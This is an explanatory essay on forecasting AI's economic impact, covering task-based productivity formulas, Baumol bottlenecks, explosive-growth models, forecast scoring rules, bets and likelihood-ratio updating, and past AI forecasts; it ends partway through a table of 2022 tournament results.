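Korinek and colleagues start from measurements of AI use and estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's work, weighted by pay, and that people used it for about 10% of the individual jobs within that 14%. The first figure comes mainly from records of what people ask Claude to do at work, and the second is a judgement based on Census surveys of firms. With cost savings of 0.30 to 0.45, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38% so far, which is too little to show up clearly in the national figures.

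Korinek and colleagues assumed their values for 2030. In the extreme scenario, over three and a half years, the affected share rises from 14% to 50%, the share of that work done with AI rises from 10% to 60%, and the saving on each job nearly doubles. They chose a cautious starting value. Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude was about four times as high, and using it in the extreme scenario would double the TFP gain.

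In the larger scenarios, GDP rises by much more than TFP (32.4% against 13.4% in the extreme one) because AI makes new equipment more profitable. Investors respond by building a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. The forecast therefore depends on a huge expansion of chips, power stations and buildings by 2030, as well as on software.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario was already too low given the data.

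### When Hulten's theorem fails

The theorem holds for small changes. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that only writes essays and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double in size. The essay's claims about what AI can't do are out of date, but the arithmetic is sound.

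Suppose people spend half their money on essays and half on buildings, and always want one essay per building. Each used to take a day to make, but an essay now takes a hundredth of a day. A pair therefore takes 1.01 days instead of 2, so the economy can make 1.98 times as many pairs. Applying Hulten's theorem with the old spending share gives a tenfold rise, which is about five times too high.

The error arises because, as essays become almost free, people spend nearly all their money on buildings, so further progress in writing barely matters. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. For example, televisions and food have become cheap, while health care and education have taken a growing share of income.

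How far spending moves depends on how readily people swap one thing for another when prices change, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, people want fixed proportions, as with the essays and buildings. At 1, they keep spending the same share on each, however cheap one becomes. Above 1, they shift spending towards whatever gets cheaper. The table shows the result of making writing 100 times faster.

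| Elasticity of substitution | Size of the economy | Share of spending on essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 50 times | 99% |

Forecasts of fast growth depend heavily on this number, but there is little evidence for its value. Acemoglu uses 0.5, as do Korinek and colleagues, and that figure goes back to an estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

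The theorem works well enough for small and moderate forecasts. Multiplying the four inputs of the extreme scenario gives 14.4%, while the full model, which allows shares to change, gives 13.4%. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 American industries and lets spending shift between them. It still finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

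The theorem also assumes that prices reflect what work is worth to everyone. The Gradient repeats an example from the journalist Callum Williams, in which a person who opposes a new building uses GPT-4 to write a 1,000-word objection in five minutes. The formula would count that as a saving, even though somebody has to answer the objection and the building may never be built.

### What the formula leaves out

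The formula leaves out new kinds of work. Acemoglu acknowledges that they could add more to output than savings on existing tasks do, but he does not include the useful ones in his estimate, though he discusses harmful ones, such as manipulative advertising, which can raise GDP while making people worse off.

The numbers are also based on AI from a few years ago. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how productivity changes as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, each with no AI or with one of 13 language models chosen at random. Using a model released a year later cut task time by a further 8%. At that pace, ten years of progress would cut it by 57%. Merali put this trend into Acemoglu's framework and estimated a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade.

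Faster work on Acemoglu's small set of tasks could not produce 20%, so Merali's forecast must also depend on AI reaching far more work. The experiment also gives some reasons to doubt the forecast. Larger models did better work by themselves, but people using them did no better than people using smaller models. The gains were also much smaller on tasks that needed several steps and other software, though participants had only a simple chatbot, and today's agents are built for such tasks.

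The most disputed omission is AI's effect on research. Acemoglu assumes that AI will not significantly change science or invention within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover AI's economic effects and then sets aside the most important ones. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out, but they acknowledge this and treat their estimate as a possible lower bound. The omission matters because faster research, unlike a one-off saving, could keep adding to growth.

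Korinek and colleagues include research in their forecast and find that it makes little difference by 2030. They assume that research spending follows the same path as a share of GDP with or without AI. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, research gets 5% more resources, and TFP growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05% a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been.

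That result follows largely from how they built the model, in which AI helps research only by making the economy richer and new ideas don't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues say the effect is probably a lower bound, and several of their reviewers agreed. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, by contrast, AI takes over some of researchers' tasks and can speed up progress a great deal, although the tasks left to people limit the gain. Even a tripling of research speed would raise TFP growth from 1% to about 3% a year, at least until ideas became harder to find. Most of the disagreement about the 2030s is over which model is closer to the truth.

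### How full automation produces explosive growth

In an ordinary growth model, machines need workers. If capital earns 40% of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 32%, so investment alone can't keep growth going for long.

Now suppose machines can do every task, including making more machines. Doubling them doubles output, because there is no shortage of workers to hold it back. If people reinvest a fraction s of output, each dollar of machines produces m dollars a year, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then the growth rate is

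g = s × m − d

In Korinek and colleagues' model, a dollar of American capital and the workers who use it produce about 29 cents of output a year. If s is 25% and d is 5%, growth is 2% when m is 0.29, 10% when m is 0.6, 20% when m is 1, and 30% when m is 1.4.

Full automation would produce explosive growth only if the machines also earned back their cost within a year or two. A computer that does the work of several accountants might easily do that. But a robot that costs $500,000 and does $40,000 of cleaning a year earns back only 8% of its cost annually (m = 0.08), and an economy of such robots would shrink.

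Research can then accelerate growth. If better designs raise m from 1 to 1.2, growth rises from 20% to 25%, and the larger economy can pay for more research. Davidson compares this with the period before about 1880, when new ideas increased the food supply, which supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop ended when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because an economy that gets richer can always build more computers.

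Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weighed nine objections to this argument. They concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's, but that regulation and shortages of land, energy and capital make high confidence in such growth unwarranted. Moll and Imas agree that, in theory, a textbook model with harmless-looking numbers easily produces explosive growth, but they doubt that its assumptions will hold.

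### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years would require five conditions to hold at once. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Somebody must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. AI must automate research and cause explosive growth in technology.

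The evidence so far favours Moll and Imas on the speed of automation. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, while their extreme scenario requires 30% by 2030. Some barriers to automation have little to do with what machines can do. For example, The Gradient notes that the technology to replace London Underground drivers, wholly or partly, has existed for decades.

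The shift in spending is a strong reason to expect a limit on how rich AI can make people, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth. Knowledge work accounts for about 37% of GDP in Korinek and colleagues' model, if pay is divided in proportion to jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI that did all of this work at no cost would make the economy only about 2.5 times as large, because the remaining 63% would limit output. If this took 30 years, it would add 3.2 percentage points a year to growth. If it took ten years, it would add almost ten points, bringing total growth to about 12% a year. Extra investment would add more.

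Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also argues that fast automation can produce a short surge in growth despite bottlenecks. Growth in its model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Korinek and colleagues get about 15% with a similar share, so the two models differ less than the public argument suggests. Neither model predicts how quickly firms will automate 30% of tasks.

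Moll and Imas's condition about buyers is serious, and many models simply assume it is met. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but total pay is only 0.5% higher. Almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who would have to spend or invest it. Korinek and colleagues' model doesn't account for unemployed workers cutting their spending and firms cutting back in response.

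Cyberattacks are a weaker objection. If they destroyed 5% of output every year, the economy would be smaller but would grow as fast as before. To cut growth by five percentage points every year, the damage would have to increase by another 5% of output each year.

The condition about research seems too strict for a short burst of growth. Korinek and colleagues reach 15% growth with almost no contribution from faster research, although they assume very capable AI and very fast adoption. But sustaining explosive growth for decades would require better technology, because the economy would eventually run out of tasks to automate.

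The five conditions also aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. If each condition had a 60% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the 8% calculated by assuming independence.

### The case for faster growth

People who expect faster growth also dispute how hard bottlenecks are to remove. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of American growth over the past 70 years came from automation, then used the results to build a model of the future in which firms gradually automate both production and research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* explains why such models don't persuade optimists. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves every task at once, but companies would actually aim their research at the slowest step, because a better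 method earns the most there. The model also assumes that new ideas speed up research only by making the economy richer, so it omits AI that directly improves AI.

Both criticisms of the model are fair, but neither shows that bottlenecks will ease. Health care and house building have been expensive for decades despite large rewards for fixing them. The optimists' forecasts depend on AI research succeeding where human research, with the same incentives, mostly has not.

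Tamay Besiroglu argues in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published by Asterisk, that double-digit growth has happened many times in poor countries catching up with rich ones. The Gradient counters that trend growth per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Catching up is easier because a poor country can buy existing machines and copy existing methods. But the precedent does show that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough to grow by 10% a year, so construction isn't an absolute barrier.

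### Can games or clinics supply the numbers?

Few people play board games for a living, so AI's wins at Go and chess can't be used to estimate the exposed share or the share worth automating, but they are relevant to the size of the saving. Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, from hard tasks, which don't. He treats AlphaZero's new chess moves as an example of how AI can improve on experts at easy tasks. AlphaFold is a mixed case, because protein folding is very complicated but biologists can observe the right answer.

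His example of a hard task is finding the cause of a persistent cough. Nobody has a large, reliable record of correct diagnoses and cures, so AI has to learn from what doctors do, and he expects it to end up about as good as an average doctor. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his forecast by about a quarter, to roughly 0.5%.

The clinical trials give him mixed support. GPT-4 alone did far better than physicians on difficult written cases, which casts doubt on his reason for expecting small gains, that AI would only match the average. But those cases had known answers, and many real coughs don't. The physicians who used GPT-4 also hardly improved, which fits the small gains he expected.

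Economists can also get a real cost saving for one task from clinics. In the Swedish screening trial, AI cut the number of mammogram readings by 44%. But one occupation is a tiny part of the economy. The 38,306 radiologists practising in the United States in 2022, at their 2025 average pay of $571,000, would earn about $22 billion a year, or 0.07% of a GDP of about $30 trillion. If AI saved a third of their hours, the formula would give a TFP gain of about 0.02%.

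The Kenyan trial is a reason for caution about W. The tool cost so little that it would pass any test of whether it was worth using, yet clinical officers seldom followed its most urgent alerts in full. A forecaster who assumed that firms get the full saving wherever AI is cheap enough would have overestimated the tool's effect.

Economists would get better estimates of time savings by timing a random sample of ordinary tasks, across many occupations, with and without AI. Researchers have mostly studied tasks that looked promising for AI, so the average time saving they report is probably too high for the rest of the economy.

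## How can a long-range forecast be judged before its date arrives?

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios run to 2030, and Amodei's compressed century of biology would end between 2032 and 2038. Students choosing a career and governments planning a budget can't wait that long. Nobody can know yet whether these forecasts are right, but a reader can check whether a forecast is precise enough to turn out wrong, how accurate similar forecasts have been, and how well it fits what has happened since it was made.

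### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast has a date, a measure, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Many old forecasts lack most of these. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could hold a sensible conversation, so whether the forecast was right depends on what "high-IQ" means. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, and it was slightly too high.

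Economic claims can also be hard to judge when it is unclear whether they are forecasts. Around 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the American economy "wants" to grow faster than 3.5% a year and could safely reach that rate in less than a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* treated this as a forecast of at least 3.5% annual growth from about 2002 and compared it with data up to 2024. Growth averaged a little over 2%. But Kurzweil wrote about what the economy was capable of, so a defender could say he never made a forecast.

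Jack Clark's claim that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years has the same problem. A testable version, with a probability chosen only as an example, might be: "There is a 25% chance that the US Food and Drug Administration will approve at least 100 new drugs in 2034, according to the agency's own list on 1 March 2035." That would be about double the roughly 50 a year it has approved recently. This forecast covers much less than Clark's claim, since physics could speed up without affecting drug approvals. Approvals could also rise because the agency relaxed its rules. Several such forecasts about different fields would come closer to what he meant.

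The rules for settling a bet on a forecast need care. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet between the economist Benjamin Moll, one other sceptic and three people who think fast growth is more likely. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. If growth were measured from the year before instead of from the peak, a recovery from a recession could decide the bet. For example, if GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 within a year, it would grow by 17.6% without exceeding its earlier level.

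The bettors also agreed to count only people in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate. If the statistical agency drops the series, a neutral arbiter will decide the bet.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster called Ana estimates the chances of ten things AI might do by 2031. She gives three of them a 70% chance each and the other seven a 5% chance each. Two of the three happen, and none of the seven do.

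The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the probability Ana gave an event and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.09 on each of the two events that happened, 0.49 on the one she thought likely that didn't happen, and 0.0025 on each of the others, for an average of 0.07.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to what happened. She scores 0.36 on each of the two hits, 1.20 on the miss and 0.05 on each of the others, for an average of 0.23.

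These numbers mean little without the scores of simple forecasts for comparison. In the table, "no change" gives every event a 1% chance. "The trend continues" gives 99% to any event that would happen if recent trends carried on, and 1% to the rest. The example assumes that recent trends point to the same three events that Ana thought likely.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
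| Ana | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| The trend continues | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 20% on every question | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| No change | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 50% on every question | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Ana's forecast easily beats a forecast of "no change". But she predicted the same events as a forecast based on the trend, and her only advantage over it is that she was less confident in them.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ana is well calibrated, since two of her three 70% events happened and none of her 5% events did. The person who said 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, because exactly two of the ten events happened, but could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, split the Brier score into a calibration part and a "refinement"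 part, which measures this ability to sort events. Ana's score of 0.069 is made up of 0.002 for calibration and 0.067 for refinement. The 20% forecaster has 0 for calibration and 0.16 for refinement.

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, 0.25 by forecasting 90%, and 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

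The two scores differ most on rare events. If explosive growth occurred, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would have a Brier score of 0.98, and one who had given it 10% would have 0.81. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster's score would be twice as bad. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score when the worst mistake is to dismiss something that then happens.

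### How long-range forecasts have done

One way to judge a forecast is to check how similar past forecasts turned out. Muehlhauser tried this for forecasts of ten years or more and could learn very little. Forecasters had usually given no probabilities, so he couldn't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Nobody had recorded what a simple baseline would have predicted. In many of the forecasting exercises, nobody seems to have planned to check the answers, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard.

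Studies of past forecasts disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises several. Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 2026 for 2046 would succeed if the event happened between 2040 and 2052. By that generous rule, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Albright reviewed forecasts that experts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. A study of mental health care found that 13 of 18 predictions made in 1981 were correct 30 years later, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in 20.

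Kott and Perconti's own study was more favourable to forecasters. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and the scientists judged accuracy to be quite high. But Kott and Perconti had dropped the vaguest predictions, and they counted a technology as available if any country had a tested prototype. Forecasting that AI will raise national income is much harder, because the technology must also spread.

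The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from Tetlock and colleagues, because their forecasters gave probabilities. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

| Question | Years ahead | Brier score of forecasters | Brier score of "no change" |
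|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | 25 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but at 25 years people still did better than a forecast of no change. They also beat a forecast that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than other forecasters on nuclear questions, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage on border questions.

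Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy questions, about things that change slowly and for known reasons. About 65% of all the answers were zero. Explosive growth is different because the leading economy has never had it. The closest comparison in the study is nuclear war. The nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others gave it 13%, so the specialists scored better when no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had. People who forecast 2% growth will likewise look like the best forecasters every year until growth takes off, if it ever does.

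### Short-run skill and nearer milestones

Long-range forecasts take decades to settle, so researchers often ask whether people who do well on short-range questions deserve more trust on long ones. Short-range skill is real. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used data from several seasons of a forecasting tournament and found a correlation of 0.70 between a person's accuracy in one season and the next, so about half of the differences between people carried over. But past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13 with how good any single forecast was. A track record is therefore a good guide to who will do better over a hundred questions, but a poor guide to who is right on a single question such as growth in the 2030s.

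It is much less clear whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long horizons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and people's views on long-run risks, so identifying the accurate forecasters would not have shown who was right about the risks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises a similar problem with ForecastBench, a test that scores AI systems as forecasters, because the questions settled so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, such as weather, sport and share prices. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in scored tournaments, so it has an interest in how AI compares with them, but its point about the questions is sound.

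Another approach is to ask about events that should happen early if the long-range forecast is correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running score for each type of forecaster. It describes applying those scores to long-range questions as an unsolved problem.

A good milestone is one where the two sides predict different results. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, and their extreme scenario needs 30% by 2030. If the share grows by the same factor each year, that scenario requires about 3.4% by mid-2027 and 8% by mid-2028. Their modest scenario has only 4% by 2030. A careful survey in mid-2028 could therefore give substantial evidence of which path the economy is on, long before GDP does. Steady growth is an assumption, though,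 and new technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so a figure of 5% in mid-2028 would count against the extreme scenario without ruling it out.

### Conditional forecasts and separate inputs

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else does. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid paths for AI up to 2030. They asked economists and other groups how likely each path was and how the economy would do on each one. Experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about whether such AI was coming. If that is right, new AI models will do little to settle the disagreement, however good they are.

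Separating the questions matters because two people can reach the same number for opposite reasons. Suppose both give explosive growth a 10% chance and think it can happen only if AI becomes extremely capable. The first person puts the chance of extreme capability at 50%, and the chance of explosive growth if that happens at 20%. The second puts them at 20% and 50%. If extremely capable AI then arrives, the first person's forecast for growth rises to 20% and the second's to 50%. Had they given only the 10% figure, this difference would have stayed hidden until explosive growth either happened or didn't.

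Conditional forecasts can be scored only if their conditions come true, so most forecasts about unlikely scenarios are never scored. They also don't measure cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during COVID. Governments were more likely to order masks when many people were dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that masks save lives. Similarly, very capable AI is more likely to appear during an investment boom, when growth would be high anyway. The paper suggests asking what would happen if somebody introduced the change immediately and everything else stayed the same.

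Economists do something similar when they break a growth forecast into inputs, as in the task-based formula, and vary them one at a time. This shows which input needs better measurement. In Acemoglu's forecast, it is the share of work that AI will reach. But if they vary four uncertain inputs within too narrow a range, they will get a precise but wrong answer. The exercise also can't reveal an effect that the formula leaves out, such as faster research.

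A forecaster's probabilities for different dates should also be consistent with one another, and this can be checked before any of those dates arrive. If an event has the same chance f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Someone who gives explosive growth a 3% chance each year, for example, should give it about 14% over five years and 46% over 20. Tetlock and colleagues found that people mostly raised their probabilities too little when the period grew from five years to 10 and 25.

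### Predicting what other careful people will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards effort on questions that nobody can settle soon. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into groups that can't talk to each other. Each person tries to predict the median forecast of the other group, and those who come closest win a prize. If you expect the other group to research the question thoroughly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

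The method can go wrong if forecasters expect one another to be lazy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They would win the same prize whether all three answered 0, all copied 100 million from a quick search, or all arrived at 500 million after serious work. If at least one of them is known to work hard, the other two do best by working hard too. People might also leave out information that they think the other group lacks. Large groups reduce that problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that nobody finds it is about 0.5%.

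Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people in June 2021, with ten questions on topics such as oil prices and COVID cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned people to a prize for the best Brier score, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or a prize drawn by lot. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring.

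That is good evidence that the method makes people try, but the questions were less than a month from settling, so it doesn't show whether careful people know anything about 2050. Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all the good forecasters underestimate AI, it rewards people for underestimating AI by the same amount. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose adding reciprocal scoring to ordinary scoring for long-range questions, and acknowledge that the gains may reach only one to five years ahead.

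### Arguments between opponents, and bets

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. Under the rules that Tetlock and colleagues propose, each side must first state the other's argument well enough to satisfy the other side. Both sides then estimate in advance how likely each result is. If sceptics give a result a 10% chance and their opponents give it 50%, the result is five times as likely on the opponents' view, and the sceptics must revise their view substantially if it happens.

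In practice this has been hard to do with AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The median probability estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. They debated at length and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. The exercise showed that no event in the next few years was likely to settle their disagreement.

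A bet makes a forecast precise and costs the loser money. In the bet on American growth, the fast-growth side staked $60,000 and the other side $240,000, of which Moll put up $40,000. The fast-growth side is risking $1 to win $4, so it comes out ahead on average if the chance of explosive growth by the end of 2033 is above 20%. The bet therefore implies that this side thinks the chance is higher than 20% and the other side thinks it is lower. The 20% comes from the odds they agreed on and shouldn't be read as anyone's estimate.

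Only five people set the bet's odds. Money would probably matter less to the fast-growth side if incomes exploded and they won, so they may have wanted better odds than their beliefs implied. Philosopher William MacAskill, one of the three on that side, arranged for any winnings to go to charity, which partly avoids this problem. The parties adjust the payments for inflation, but nobody has put money aside, so the bet relies on their reputations.

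Because of the bet's threshold, Moll would win if growth were 2%, 12% or the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas use as their baseline, so a win would not show which of these to expect next. Moll might even win narrowly under Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with total growth of 15% in 2030, because the bet is about output per person. If the population grew by half a percent, output per person would rise by about 14.4%.

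In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes an older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, with a longer period and a higher threshold. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. The energy condition would capture a huge industrial boom that the national accounts had measured badly.

### How much should one result change a forecast?

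A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A reader can update the claim's starting probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio and converting the result back to a probability.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey in which economists gave, on average, a 14% chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That is equivalent to rapid progress in 140 of 1,000 possible futures and slower progress in the other 860. If a certain result would turn up in 60% of the rapid futures and 30% of the slower ones, a likelihood ratio of 2, it would appear in 84 rapid futures and 258 slower ones. Someone who sees the result should then give rapid progress 84 chances in 342, or about 25%. If the result were equally likely in both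 kinds of future, the probability would stay at 14%, however impressive the result looks.

Another victory by a program that trained on millions of games against itself would be close to that second case, because AI has been winning this way since 2016. If a laboratory announced such a win in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, it might have had a 95% probability in a rapid future and 90% in a slow one. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, which would raise a 14% probability of the rapid future to just under 15%.

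GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 deserves more weight, because the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games for itself. The result came after the economists had given their answers. How much more weight it deserves is a matter of judgement. Someone who thought the result twice as likely in a rapid future as in a slower one would raise their probability of a rapid future to 25%. Someone who noticed that the games still have stable rules and instant feedback might put the result's likelihood at 60% in a rapid future and 45% in a slower one, and so raise their probability only to 18%. No data set contains these likelihoods, so it is useful to write them down before the result comes out.

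Even the larger change has a small effect on a growth forecast. If explosive growth has a 10% chance with rapid AI progress and no chance otherwise, raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 25% raises the probability of explosive growth from 1.4% to 2.5%.

A trial with patients lets us calculate part of the ratio. In the Kenyan trial, the adjusted odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI tool, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Under the usual statistical assumptions, that result is about twice as likely if the tool cuts the odds of failure by a tenth as it is if the tool does nothing. Anyone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now favour the first by about two to one. The result is only about a seventh as likely if the tool halves the odds as it is if the tool does nothing. The trial is therefore modest evidence for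 a small benefit and fairly strong evidence against a very large one.

How strongly the trial bears on rapid AI progress is again a judgement, and the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. The clinics used a model from 2024, so their patients' results would have been about the same whatever AI can do in 2030. The trial is better evidence on whether good tools quickly improve care. The clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the tool's most urgent alerts. If that had a 40% chance of happening in a world where good tools soon improve care, and a 60% chance in a world where they don't, someone who thought the two worlds equally likely should lower their probability for the first from 50% to 40%.

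These calculations go badly wrong when people count the same evidence more than once. If one model sets ten new benchmark records, they mostly reflect its skill at tests of that kind, so together they may deserve a ratio not much above 2. Treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, would raise 14% to more than 99%. The same problem arises with ten trials of one tool in similar clinics. Companies also announce their successes more readily than their failures, so a reader should ask how likely they were to hear of some success in either future.

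## How have forecasts about AI fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

People have made dated forecasts about AI since the 1950s, so many can now be checked. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 machines still could not clean a house or follow an ordinary conversation.

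### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would reach general human-level ability. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and those still open were much like those that had already failed. A forecast of "about 20 years" with no supporting argument is therefore very weak evidence, even from an expert. The past failures don't show that the next such forecast will fail, since someone who says "20 years" every year will eventually be right.

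Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked AI researchers the same questions in several years, so their results show how the researchers' forecast dates have moved. The latest answers in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Each date is the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

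| Year of survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This differs from the older pattern, in which forecasts always put human-level AI about 20 years away.

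The forecasts in the two columns are inconsistent, however. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. Yet the researchers expected machines to become able to do every occupation 69 to 104 years after they could outperform people at every task. Forecasts that shift by decades when the wording changes are a weak basis for planning, even when they come from thousands of specialists.

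In 2016, researchers also forecast when AI would reach narrower milestones. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in about 2050, and a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop worker by about 2022. No robot could do this by 2022, but by the autumn of 2026 AI was proving theorems far harder than anything in the Putnam.

### The 2022 tournament

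In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, 38 of which have since resolved. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
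|---|---|---|
| Models' score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Models' score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Models' score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

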